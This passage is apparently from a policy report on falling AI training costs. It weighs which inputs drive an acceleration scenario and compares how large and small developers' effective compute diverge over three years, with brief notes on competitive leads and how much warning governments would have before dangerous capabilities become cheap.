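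The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurement would help most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. This ranking of inputs could change in a model that included experimental compute, but it agrees with the three-year table, where the algorithmic rate also mattered far more than anything else.

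### Who gains from lower costs

Pilz and colleagues describe two ways that falling costs change who can build what. Through the access effect, more developers can afford a capability that was previously limited to the richest. Through the performance effect, every developer can reach a higher level of capability with the same budget. The largest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread to other developers.

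At a combined rate of 3.9× a year, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $10 million after 1.7 years and $100,000 after about five. But the developer with $100 million also advances during that time. The next table compares a large developer whose budget grows 3.5× a year with a small one whose budget stays at $1 million. It measures effective compute relative to what $100 million buys today.

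| | Today | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer's budget | $100 million | $4.3 billion |
| Large developer's effective compute | 1 | 2,500 |
| Small developer's effective compute | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Small developer's delay | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |

The delay is how long ago the large developer had the effective compute that the small one has now, assuming that the large developer's budget also grew 3.5× a year in the past. In three years, the small developer's effective compute grows 59-fold, which brings it more than halfway to what $100 million buys today. It still falls further behind, but only because the large developer's budget keeps growing. If both budgets stayed constant, the large developer would continue to have 100 times as much effective compute as the small one.

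Real delays could be longer or shorter than this. Methods that save more compute in larger training runs favour large developers. Small developers catch up faster when they can train on a leading model's answers or copy published methods. They catch up more slowly when laboratories keep their methods secret, though anyone can still buy better chips. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, others don't need to train their own model, and access depends only on the cost of running the published one.

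Which effect matters more depends on what people do with the capability. In a contest, such as finding flaws in software before an opponent does, the relative lead may decide the outcome, and lower costs don't remove that lead. Some dangers arise once a model reaches a certain level of capability, such as Ho's example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If the cost of training one falls as fast as his estimates suggest, novices could soon afford to train it themselves, however far ahead the best laboratories are by then. The large developers' models are likely to show such an ability first, which gives some warning. In the $100 million example, governments would have 3.4 years to prepare before the training cost fell to $1 million if algorithmic progress were 3× a year, but 1.8 years if it were 10×.
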